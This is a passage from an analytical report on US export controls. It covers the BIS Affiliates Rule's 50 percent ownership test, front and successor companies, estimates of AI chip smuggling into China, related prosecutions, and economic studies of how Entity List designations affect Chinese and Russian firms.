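| E | D 50%, others 50% | 50% | 13.75% | Yes |
| F | A 49%, a friendly co-owner 51% | 49% | 49% | No |
| G | F 100% | None | 49% | No |

A owns 30 percent of C and B owns 25 percent. Neither owns half, but the rule adds their stakes together to get 55 percent, even if A and B have no connection to each other.

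D is restricted because C is. As Kharon explains, the count starts again at each level, so a company that is half owned by a restricted company is also restricted, and E is therefore restricted because D is. The listed firms' economic share is the product of the stakes along the chain, so it falls to 27.5 percent (55 percent of 50 percent) and then to 13.75 percent (half of that). The restriction can continue down a chain of 50 percent holdings of any length, even when the listed firms are entitled to only a small share of the profits.

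F is allowed to buy, although A has a much larger interest in F than in E. The co-owner might be an old business partner who has promised to vote as A wishes, and A might choose the directors and buy everything F produces. None of this matters, because the rule is based on ownership, not control. G is also unrestricted, because F is its only owner.

If B owned half of the co-owner, the co-owner would be restricted too. Its 51 percent would then count along with A's 49, and sales to both F and G would need licences. An exporter that sells to F therefore also has to find out who owns the co-owner.

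The rule also covers only the companies that a listed firm owns. If an unlisted holding company owns all of A, listing A does not cover the holding company or its other subsidiaries, including new ones. The corporate group could leave A as it is and buy through a sister company.

A company restricted because of its owners faces the strictest terms that apply to any of them. Suppose two restricted companies, A and B, together own half of C. Exports to A all need a licence, which is presumed denied, while exports to B need one only for goods on the Commerce Control List and are reviewed case by case. C faces A's terms even if A owns 1 percent of it and B owns 49 percent, because BIS disregards how the stakes are divided once they total at least 50 percent. Footnotes to an owner's listing pass down the ownership chain in the same way.

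### Why ownership and not control

Exporters can often look up the percentage of shares that one company holds in another. Control is harder to establish because it means judging contracts, family ties, board seats and informal promises, many of which leave no public record. But an ownership threshold has the same drawback as a chip threshold, which is that companies can stay below it. A 49 percent stake avoids the Affiliates Rule in much the way that the H20 avoided the 2023 thresholds.

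BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. A 25 percent threshold would restrict F, but A could sell more shares to its partner and keep only 24 percent. A lower threshold would also restrict companies in which a listed firm is a passive investor with no say in what they buy. It would probably catch more innocent companies than evaders, since only evaders have a reason to rearrange their shares.

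BIS chose to treat a large minority stake or a shared board member as a "red flag", which means the exporter has to make further enquiries before shipping. If these show that F will pass the goods to A, the sale is illegal under both the old and new standards. The case is harder when F uses the goods itself, under A's direction and for A's benefit. BIS then has to list F by name, which the committee can do whatever the size of A's stake.

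The chip rule of November 2026 covers control as well as ownership. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to check whether anyone in China or certain other countries owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. These checks are more practical for AI chips than they would be for all goods, because a small number of sellers ship the chips in orders large enough to justify investigating each customer. A distributor of valves or screws with thousands of small customers could not do the same.

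### Due diligence, appeals and retaliation

The rule would clearly have covered the new subsidiaries of Biren and Zhipu. Any company that Zhipu wholly owned would be restricted from the day it was registered, without officials having to notice it, propose listing it or vote on it. This spares BIS a great deal of work, but most of it moves to exporters, who have to trace the ownership of each foreign company in a deal.

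An exporter that knows a buyer has a listed shareholder but cannot establish the size of the stake must resolve the question or apply for a licence, unless an exception applies. If it ships anyway, it may face more than a paperwork charge, because officials may conclude that it knew a violation was about to occur, according to BIS guidance quoted by the National Law Review. Liability is strict, so even a careful exporter that has never heard of the listed shareholder commits a violation if listed parties own half of the buyer, and its good faith affects only the penalty.

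BIS acknowledged that ownership structures in some countries are opaque and accurate records are hard to get. It still expected the burden to be moderate, because exporters already check ownership for Treasury sanctions and can buy the information from specialist vendors. This is only partly convincing. Exporters can use the same methods, but the Treasury has sanctioned Chinese firms mainly over their dealings with countries like Iran, so exporters' existing research often doesn't cover the companies they need to check for BIS. A large chip company can pay for new research, but a small manufacturer may decide that Chinese customers are no longer worth the trouble.

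BIS expected the suspension to reduce licence applications by 245 over the year, or about one for every 80 of the 20,000 companies. For the December 2024 listings, it had expected more than one application per firm added. The difference must be partly because many affiliates buy nothing American. But some exporters would surely stop selling without applying, and BIS's estimate does not include the business they would lose.

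The Affiliates Rule also shifts the burden to the affiliate. Previously, a subsidiary was unrestricted unless a majority of the committee voted to list it. Under the rule, it is restricted automatically and, to be released, must ask the committee to modify its owner's entry, which requires a unanimous vote. This applies even to a half-owned joint venture that makes kitchen appliances. BIS eased the rule's introduction with a temporary licence, due to expire after about two months, for trade with many affiliates in allied countries and for joint ventures with American or allied partners.

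Chinese retaliation stopped the rule. Adding 20,000 companies in a day made the Entity List look much more like a restriction on the whole country, and Beijing's reaction was correspondingly severe. Egan, Fisch and colleagues point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that BIS suspended the whole rule, including for affiliates of non-Chinese listed firms. A Russian arms supplier's subsidiary therefore also benefited from the truce over Chinese trade, unless Treasury sanctions covered it separately.

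The rule was in force for only six weeks, with a temporary licence in place throughout, which was too short a time to show whether it reduced diversion. It has since been suspended, and listed firms have had more than a year to sell stakes down to 49 percent. If it returns in January, it will add little to the countrywide control on AI chips. It would matter more for goods that most Chinese companies can still buy freely, such as spare parts, measuring instruments and general-purpose software. Listed chipmakers and toolmakers need large quantities of these goods and can easily get them through a half-owned subsidiary.

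## Detecting front companies and successor firms

If the Affiliates Rule returns, it will cover companies that listed parties formally own, but many companies that buy for a listed firm or carry on its business have other owners. A front company hides the restricted party's role in a purchase. A successor firm takes over the restricted party's business, staff or assets, and may do so openly, but it starts out unlisted. BIS has to identify such companies one at a time. Journalists and private researchers have found some of the best-documented ones using company registers, patent filings, customs data, tender notices and satellite images.

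### SMEE and AMIES

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is China's leading maker of lithography (chip-printing) machines. BIS listed it in 2022. In February 2025 SMEE spun off AMIES Technology, an unlisted lithography company. Kharon found in patent data that SMEE had since made AMIES the owner or co-owner of several thousand patents. Starting in December 2025, SMEE also sold AMIES two wholly owned subsidiaries, a metals processor and an investment company.

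The patents are the clearest evidence of the link. A new company can easily have a different name and different directors, but to enforce a patent it generally has to be publicly registered as the owner. Kharon also found that the two companies share board members, two minority shareholders and several state-owned parents. An AMIES employee told a Chinese newspaper that its "core personnel and technical assets" had come from SMEE's group. In August 2025, six months after its founding, AMIES held a ceremony to mark the delivery of its 500th machine, a total that almost certainly includes machines SMEE built.

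None of this proves evasion. SMEE's business appeared to have stalled, and companies often use a spin-off to separate products they can sell now from long-term research. AMIES concentrates on machines for packaging finished chips, work that does not need the most precise lithography. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Kharon that the spin-off could well have legitimate motives, but that AMIES can buy American goods more easily than SMEE could. That easier access matters more to BIS than the motives, because BIS can list a firm for a future risk without proving why anyone founded it. BIS has not listed AMIES. The Affiliates Rule would probably not cover it either, because AMIES looks like a sister company of SMEE, not a subsidiary.

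Former staff can also continue a sanctioned firm's business at a new company. After the United States cut off Sugon, a Chinese computer maker with military customers, some of its former executives founded Nettrix. Within six months Nettrix was one of China's largest makers of AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, a summary of a 2024 New York Times investigation. Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft did business with it legally. Executives everywhere leave to start rival firms, so a shared work history is much weaker evidence of a successor firm than thousands of transferred patents.

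### Plants across the street

A chip plant is much harder to hide than a trading company, but its owner can divide a site among separate legal entities. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) used corporate links and satellite images to map a network of Chinese plants that they believe Huawei controls. Only some were on the Entity List. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up working with gallium nitride (a material used in power electronics), was building across the street from PXW, a listed producer of advanced chips. At SMIC, an automated overhead track could move silicon wafers between a listed plant and an unlisted one, so the company could run the two as a single factory.

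Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from US companies. Patel and colleagues argued that the network's unlisted plants could import nearly all the tools their listed neighbours needed and then share them.

The images show that sharing tools would be easy, but Patel and colleagues do not document any particular tool moving from one plant to another. The layout also has innocent explanations. Chipmakers cluster where they can get pure water, steady power and local subsidies, and a company might use an overhead track to share testing or storage between an old production line and a new one. Settling whether the plants share tools would require an inspector inside the building, and China would have to admit one.

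Five weeks after the article appeared, BIS made its 140 additions of December 2024, including the ten companies it thought might help Huawei. Patel and colleagues consider this plant-by-plant approach hopeless, because new entities can form faster than BIS can list them. They argue that the United States should assume a tool anywhere in China can end up in any Chinese plant. The resulting countrywide control on tools would also stop sales to plants that really make only simple chips.

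### Shares passed to family and associates

In September 2020 BIS listed the British businessman Graham Avery and one of his companies, PremiAir Aerospace, for involvement in a scheme to buy helicopters for an Iranian military user. Avery has denied any knowledge of such a scheme. Kharon found in British corporate records that he had transferred several of his other companies to associates and relatives, both before and after the listing. On 1 October 2025, two days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, he transferred his wholly owned company The Pine Estate Management to two people close to him, half to each, which put it outside the rule's scope.

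The timing of the transfers is suggestive, but the case for evasion is weak. Avery had made similar transfers in 2022, 2023 and 2024, when no ownership rule applied, so he may have been gradually passing property to his family. Judging by their names, several of the companies deal in land or buildings and have little use for American aircraft parts. He also kept his interests in more than a dozen other companies, including some in aviation, where export controls would matter most.

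Kharon describes a Chinese case with stronger signs. In July 2021 BIS listed Beijing E-Science, a laboratory equipment supplier, and its manager, but not its majority owner. Seven days later the owner founded Microblox Technology, a similar business at the same address, where the manager holds a supervisory role. These matches together are probably not a coincidence, though any one of them could be. Kharon does not report that Microblox passed any goods to E-Science, and the owner was free to start another business. The Affiliates Rule would not cover Microblox, because BIS never listed its owner.

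### Trading companies that buy for others

Some companies exist mainly to buy restricted goods and resell them. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese firms that form to trade in AI chips and operate until the United States lists them. Their deals ranged from a few hundred chips to one sale worth $103 million, and the buyers included state-owned companies and sanctioned firms that work with the Chinese defence industry. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the largest sale at about 2,000 chips, for which the manufacturer would have charged about $50 million.

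Reporters uncovered this trade largely by talking to the sellers. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so vendors have little reason to hide. According to Epoch AI, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. A vendor may know nothing about how the chips entered the country, so listing the vendor would have little effect on whoever brought them in.

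### Evading a list and evading a countrywide control

A front for a listed firm can be in the same city as the firm, and it can legally buy a wide range of American goods for its own use. If it passes them on to the listed firm, there is no customs record because the goods don't cross a border. Investigators therefore have to work out who is behind the company from its owners, directors, patents and addresses. AMIES, Microblox and the plants in Huawei's network all raise this problem.

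A front company that evades the countrywide control on AI chips has to buy them outside China, or pretend that they will stay outside, and someone has to move them across a border. This leaves physical evidence, such as shipping records, missing stock and chips on sale where no one could have imported them legally. Investigators can often show that chips were smuggled without knowing who finally received them.

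Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, is one of the two largest suspected cases. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. That gap is grounds for suspicion whoever owns the company. The ownership has been harder to establish, and C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks in public records, could conclude only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

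BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). BIS thus used a listing to enforce a countrywide control. However, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) suggests that the listing may not cover weaker chips.

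Some buyers are subject to both controls. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that universities on the US blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, from companies without the proper credentials. A listed university that uses a front to hide its name still has to get the chips into China.

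### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate for the number of actual chips is lower, at 466,000, because some are more powerful than an H100. The smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's AI computing power and more than 300 times what DeepSeek used to train V3, though smugglers delivered much of that computing power in small lots to many buyers. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

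The institute averaged two calculations to get this figure. The first starts from known cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, discounts them for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median is 700,000.

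Both calculations depend heavily on guesswork. The known cases come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Megaspeed and a group of defendants connected with the server maker Super Micro, account for 89 percent. If Megaspeed lost no chips, the total would fall to about 171,000. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80 percent, and the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10 percent as at 80 percent. For the other calculation, Epoch AI assumes that a typical vendor sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

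Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about a tenth of the training capacity China acquired that year. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its vendor calculation on the CNAS method, so the agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

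Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $34,000 a chip, the price implied by the Megaspeed figures, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 94,000 chips, or a fifth of the estimated total. Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, because customs agencies often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. A Malaysian server that reaches China through Singapore can therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China.

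Counting individual shipments gives a much smaller total. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the documents named. Someone who smuggles chips inside servers has good reason not to name them, so such a count can prove that a route exists but can't reliably measure its size.

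### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on particular fronts comes from criminal cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a further set of arrests in March 2026, and the most recent large case is in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). These four cases show the range:

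| Case | Alleged scale | What prosecutors point to |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro defendants | Servers worth $2.5 billion | A buyer in Southeast Asia without the capacity to use what it ordered |
| Technology company owner near Los Angeles | Servers worth over $300 million | False paperwork and shipments through other countries |
| Three people arrested in March 2026 | 750 servers worth $170 million | False certificates that the servers were not for China |
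| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100 chips | A property company that had never completed a property deal |

The $2.5 billion covers everything the suspected front bought. Prosecutors specify only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, but Epoch AI infers from the indictment that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion total went there. The defendants include a co-founder of Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty, and a former manager in Taiwan, who is still at large. A Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to provide information and testify. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

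EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles case, the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left. Exports to either country didn't need a licence at the time, so no official had to examine the buyer before the chips shipped. BIS closed that gap with its November 2026 licence requirement.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly reached China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". If that is true, better customer checks by Nvidia might not have helped, because someone who understood the checks was helping the smugglers.

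### When faster listing helps

BIS could try to beat fronts by listing them faster. For illustration, suppose it takes nine months to find and list a front, and the buyer takes one month to replace it. Each cycle lasts ten months and the buyer can place orders in nine of them, so supply is open 90 percent of the time. In general:

Share of time open = L ÷ (L + R)

L is the number of months BIS takes to list a front company, and R is the number of months the buyer takes to replace it. The table gives the share for other values of L and R.

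| Time to list | Replacement ready in advance | Replaced in 1 month | Replaced in 3 months | Replaced in 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 100% | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 9 months | 100% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 months | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 month | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

If a buyer takes one month to replace a listed front company, cutting the time BIS takes to list each front from 24 months to nine raises the share of time the buyer has no supply from 4 percent to 10 percent. Cutting it from three months to one raises that share from 25 percent to 50 percent. Faster listing therefore achieves little until it is nearly as fast as replacement. Making replacement three times slower has the same effect as making listing three times faster, because only the ratio of the two times matters. If the buyer sets up the next front before losing the current one, supply is never interrupted,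 however fast BIS works.

In practice, listing a firm can take a very long time. US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and its listing was the first since October 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). BIS had added nobody to the list for more than a year, a period that overlapped almost entirely with the trade truce with China. Nvidia, Megaspeed's main supplier, had stopped selling to it in June 2025 (Evertiq, 2026, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*), 17 months before the listing.

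Registering a new front company can be very fast, but the company also needs a bank account, a plausible business and a supplier willing to sell to it. If it wants thousands of AI chips, it needs a data centre as well, or a convincing story about one. The founding date of Microblox might suggest that a front can be replaced in a week. If every front could be replaced that quickly, supply would be open 81 percent of the time even if BIS listed each one within a month. But the Western partnership that Kharon cites for Microblox came three years after its founding.

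The formula overstates the effect of BIS's listings because it ignores stockpiling. A buyer who can order only half the time can make up for it by ordering twice as much. AI chips remain useful for years, so a developer may need a front company to work only once. Faster listing is more useful against a customer that needs a steady flow of spare parts and servicing, such as a chip plant, or against a successor like AMIES, because SMEE could not quickly supply patents and engineers to yet another company.

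### Addresses and warning signs

Listing an address slows the replacement of a restricted firm, because a new company at the same address is restricted from its first day. In June 2024 BIS listed eight addresses in Hong Kong that it associated with shell companies sending goods to Russia. The same method would have covered Microblox as soon as it opened, even if BIS hadn't noticed it. A trading company with no equipment could escape the restriction by moving to another office within days. Listing would work better for a chip plant, which can't move, because the restriction would apply even if the plant changed its owner or name. The harm to innocent tenants could be considerable in Hong Kong, where many buildings have hundreds of companies sharing an address.

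Sellers can also look for warning signs like those in the prosecutions. Janford was a property company with no property business, and the buyer in the Super Micro case ordered more servers than it had room for. These signs are more useful than a recent founding date because they indicate whether the customer could plausibly use what it ordered.

When front companies are rare, even a good warning sign flags mostly honest customers. Suppose that 10 of a seller's 1,000 new customers are fronts, and that a sign appears in 8 of the fronts and in 5 percent of the others. The seller would then flag about 58 customers, of whom 50 would be innocent. Refusing all 58 would be unreasonable, but visiting them would be reasonable, at least if each wants to spend millions of dollars. For cheap parts, a visit would cost more than the sale is worth.

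### Inspections and location checks

An inspection after the sale checks whether the goods are where the customer promised they would be. The count at Megaspeed suggests this can be useful, but the Super Micro case suggests that counting alone is not enough. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a check in August 2025, but EconoTimes reports that prosecutors believe the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies, and that people working for the buyer later altered serial-number labels before a visit by the Commerce Department. An inspector should therefore choose machines at random, switch them on and confirm their identity electronically, preferably with little notice.

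BIS cannot inspect abroad without help from the host country. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to an interview with Malaysia's trade minister quoted by Fortune (2025). In its November 2026 rule, BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a worse position in the export-control system. These threats may persuade a government that wants American data centres, but they don't give BIS access to chips already in China.

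Location verification would replace some of these visits. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department to explore it. Three months later, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, urged the department to try anti-diversion technology in Malaysia, with faster customs clearance for chips that have it. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in southern Malaysia receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back, and so it cannot be in China.

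A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because network delays can make a nearby chip seem far away. A chip that stops replying might be in China, or in a Malaysian data centre with a broken connection. The seller would have to follow up each case, but could do so within days instead of waiting for an annual inspection. Chips without a suitable key would still need physical checks, and the test doesn't reveal who is using a chip remotely.

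Location checks would do far more to enforce the countrywide chip controls than to enforce the Entity List. An inspector enforcing a countrywide control mostly needs to know where a chip is, while enforcing a listing also requires knowing whose it is. A chip in Shanghai could belong to a listed firm or to its unlisted neighbour, and in Huawei's network the two firms' plants may be a few dozen metres apart.

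### Penalties on sellers

Past smuggling of US technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The maximum civil fine for a large illegal export is twice the value of the transaction, which is a strong deterrent for a manufacturer if officials enforce it. A server maker that earns 10 percent on a $100 million sale makes $10 million but risks a $200 million fine, so the sale loses money on average if the chance of the full fine is above 5 percent.

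Brokers earn much more on each sale. In the $103 million deal of 2024, the chips would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer, leaving a margin of up to $53 million. With a maximum fine of $206 million, the deal would be worth the risk unless the chance of paying the fine was above 26 percent. Epoch AI's central guess is that only about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, and prosecutors do not win every case.

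Stronger penalties would therefore work best on manufacturers and distributors with staff and assets in the United States or an allied country. These companies also have the customer records and engineers to check where their products go. A prison sentence may deter their executives more than a fine that shareholders pay. A broker in Shenzhen who never leaves China and breaks no Chinese law by reselling the chips has little reason to fear either penalty.

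## Measuring what happens to firms that are listed

A listing can hurt a firm even if the firm evades the restrictions, because front companies charge a markup and cautious suppliers stay away. Economists have tried to use company accounts to measure the effect. Their estimates range from heavy losses among Chinese firms to gains among Russian ones.

### Comparing listed and unlisted firms

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because BIS tends to list important firms, which are often large and growing. The listed firms that Albertson and colleagues studied had average revenue of about 700 million yuan before listing, roughly five times the average for unlisted firms in the same industries. Such a firm might keep growing after its listing, but more slowly than it would have otherwise.

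Researchers deal with this by using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in listed firms with the change in similar unlisted firms:

Effect = (listed firms after − before) − (unlisted firms after − before)

Suppose a listed firm's revenue rises from 100 to 110 while revenue at similar unlisted firms rises from 100 to 150. If the listed firm would otherwise have reached 150 too, the effect of the listing is 10 − 50, or −40. Its revenue is 27 percent lower than it would have been, even though it rose.

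The method's weak point is its assumption that, without the listing, the listed firms would have kept moving in line with the comparison group. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the listing, as Albertson and colleagues did, but nobody can observe how the listed firms would have done afterwards had they not been listed. If BIS lists a chipmaker just as the firm wins a big military contract, the firm would otherwise have outgrown its peers, and the method understates its loss. The method overstates the loss if BIS tends to list firms at the peak of their success, because their growth would probably have slowed anyway.

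BIS also lists firms in different years. Older versions of the method could include firms listed in 2019 in the comparison group for firms listed in 2021. If the 2019 firms are still shrinking, the 2021 firms look healthier than they should. Albertson and colleagues used a newer version that compares listed firms only with firms still unlisted at the time. This version gives more weight to unlisted firms that resemble the listed ones. If p is the probability that a firm with given characteristics belongs to the listed group, its weight is p ÷ (1 − p). A firm with a probability of 20 percent gets a weight of 0.25, so it counts about 12 times as much as a firm with a probability of 2 percent.

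Many listed firms disclose too little financial data to measure what happens to them after listing. Albertson and colleagues searched Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, for 1,227 listed firms that had an address in China. They found some financial data for 660, but only 149 had enough for the analysis, including at least three years of accounts after the listing. The data run from 2012 to 2024, so the sample excludes firms listed after 2022, such as the chip designer Biren and all 140 additions of December 2024.

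The sample also seems to have no very large firms. Firms averaged 637 employees before listing, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 373. A single company with Huawei's workforce of roughly 200,000 would have made the spread far larger, so either the sample lacks such companies or the researchers trimmed extreme values. The results therefore describe mid-sized firms listed several years ago, not today's leading AI developers.

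### What the Chinese firms lost

Albertson and colleagues report these average effects over the five years after a listing:

| Measure | Reported change | Change if the figure is an unconverted logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Intangible assets (such as patents and software) | −61% | −46% |
| Revenue | −58% | −44% |
| Cash | −51% | −40% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% | −36% |
| Short-term liabilities | −42% | −34% |
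| Total assets | −36% | −30% |
| Employees | −33% | −28% |
| Profit, solvency ratio, current ratio | No significant change | No significant change |

The last column converts the results into ordinary percentages because Albertson and colleagues estimated the effects in logarithms, as economists often do, and do not state whether they had already converted them. A coefficient of −0.58 means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.58), or 44 percent, and the losses are large with or without the conversion.

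All of these losses are relative to similar unlisted firms. If unlisted firms' revenue grew from 100 to 140, a 58 percent loss would put the average listed firm's revenue at about 59.

Neither the solvency ratio (the share of a firm's assets that its owners have financed) nor the current ratio (short-term assets relative to short-term debts) changed significantly, so the listed firms shrank without getting noticeably closer to bankruptcy. They seem to have spent their cash first and kept their factories. They also cut staff more slowly than sales fell, as a firm would if it expected to recover. Profit held up surprisingly well given how far revenue fell. Subsidies may explain this, or firms that went from profit to loss may have dropped out of the estimate, which uses the logarithm of profit and so can't include losses.

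The losses grew over time:

| | One year after listing | Five years after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −35% | −82% |
| Employees | −17% | −64% |

The columns cover different sets of firms. Only firms listed before 2020 had five years of accounts after listing, and BIS had listed far fewer Chinese firms by then. Part of the increase may therefore reflect harsher effects on the early targets rather than losses that kept growing at every firm. An 82 percent loss of revenue by 2027 is not a safe forecast for a firm listed in 2022.

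An export control restricts what a firm can buy, so the reason its sales fall this much is not obvious. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products made without American parts may be worse, customers may see a listed firm as a risky supplier, or the firm may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. They cannot separate these explanations with their data. Which one is right matters for policy, because a firm that loses foreign customers but keeps its technology may still be able to supply the Chinese military.

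As a check, the researchers paired each listed firm with a randomly drawn unlisted one in the same industry, favouring firms with similar revenue, assets and profit. They repeated the draw many times and found similar declines. Using the same method to compare industries, they found that revenue fell in all of them, but fastest in electronics and computers, which depend heavily on American technology. Computer firms cut jobs within a year, while electronics firms faced higher costs. Yet neither group's assets fell significantly, and Albertson and colleagues suspect that the Chinese state was supporting some of these firms.

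### Survivors and relocated business

The finding on solvency is weaker than it looks because a firm had to report at least three years of accounts after its listing to enter the sample. A firm that collapsed within two years therefore could not affect the result. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they cannot tell whether a firm that leaves the database has closed or just stopped reporting.

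The missing firms could bias the revenue estimate in either direction. If they failed, the true average loss is larger than 58 percent. But Orbis gets much of its data from firms that want a credit rating to borrow abroad. A listed firm that found generous lenders in China might stop reporting while doing well, and in that case the true loss is smaller.

A harder problem is that the researchers could not systematically see whether listed firms moved business to new related companies. Suppose a listed firm with revenue of 100 loses sales worth 20 and moves another 38 to an unlisted sister company with the same owners. The firm's accounts show a 58 percent fall in revenue, although its owners have lost only 20 in sales. Accounts that cover the firm and its subsidiaries would still include business moved to a subsidiary, but not business moved to a sister company.

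Some of the results fit this explanation well. Intangible assets fell most, while the researchers found no significant change in tangible ones such as buildings and machines. A firm can transfer patents and software by signing a contract, but moving a factory is much harder. Albertson and colleagues suggest instead that licences and technology lost value without American components. Both explanations are plausible, and in SMEE's accounts, its transfer of patents to AMIES would look much like a loss of value.

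The paper describes its results as a sign that listed firms have "limited options to circumvent" their dependence on American supplies. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers cannot see whether a listed firm's business has moved to a new company, which is the main way around that dependence. To find out, they would need to add up the accounts of all the companies with the same owners, directors or former staff and check whether the total fell too. Such moves probably do not explain the whole loss, because a new company also needs customers, permits and suppliers, but nobody has measured how much of it they explain.

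### More research and more patents

A review by Albertson and colleagues cites four papers, all from 2024 and 2025, that report increases in innovation, research intensity or patent filings after firms are listed. If these findings are right, a listing could shrink a firm now and make it a stronger competitor later.

Research intensity is a poor measure of this because it is research spending divided by revenue. If revenue falls by 58 percent and research spending stays the same, intensity rises to 2.4 times its old level. Patent filings are somewhat better evidence, but a firm can file many patents of little value, and a patent for a replacement part does not show that the part is as good as the American original. Albertson and colleagues found that intangible assets partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years, which they think may reflect new patents, but revenue had not recovered by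 then.

He and Lyu (2025), another paper in the review, found that innovation also rose at unlisted companies in the same business group as a listed firm. These companies may be innovating more because they expect to be listed next. The group may also be moving its research to companies that can still buy American equipment, in which case the listed firm's patent count understates what the group can do.

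Controls on goods can have the same effect. In 2007 the United States restricted certain exports to China that might have military uses. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese firms exposed to the controls raised their research spending by roughly 50 percent and filed more patents. This is better evidence than a rise in intensity because it shows a change in spending itself. Similarly, after China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, in 2010, industries elsewhere that relied on the metals began to innovate more. So a government cannot avoid this response by controlling goods instead of named firms. But a listing confines the strongest incentive to the named firm and its associates, while a countrywide control gives every Chinese buyer a reason to pay for a domestic substitute.

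### Russian firms and state support

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union sanctioned hundreds of Russian firms by name. *The sword and the shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2019) found that these firms lost revenue, assets and employees compared with unsanctioned ones. In a talk about the same research, also titled *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn (2022) put the average losses at a quarter of revenue, half of asset value and a third of employees.

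Firms that the Russian government considered strategic did much better. Ahn and Ludema identified these firms from official lists, such as lists of firms important to national defence, rather than guessing from the outcome which ones the state would protect. The protection cancelled the estimated effect on strategic firms' revenue and about half the effect on their assets and employment.

Ahn argues that this kind of protection does not mean that sanctions have failed, because the government has to pay for it. He estimated the firms' losses at $95 billion and the cost of shielding the strategic ones at another $77 billion, which together equal about 7.5 percent of Russia's 2013 GDP. The $77 billion is what strategic firms would have lost without protection, not what the state spent. A government contract might cost the state less than the loss it offsets if the state needed the work anyway.

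In *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, Nigmatulina (2023) used accounts from more than 600,000 Russian firms and found that sanctioned firms ended up with 38 percent more capital and over a fifth more revenue than if they had followed the same trend as unsanctioned firms. They also won more government contracts, were more likely to receive subsidies and took out more short-term loans. The Russian government gave one sanctioned bank the sole contract to service the wholesale electricity market, worth $36 billion, and hired a sanctioned builder for the bridge to Crimea.

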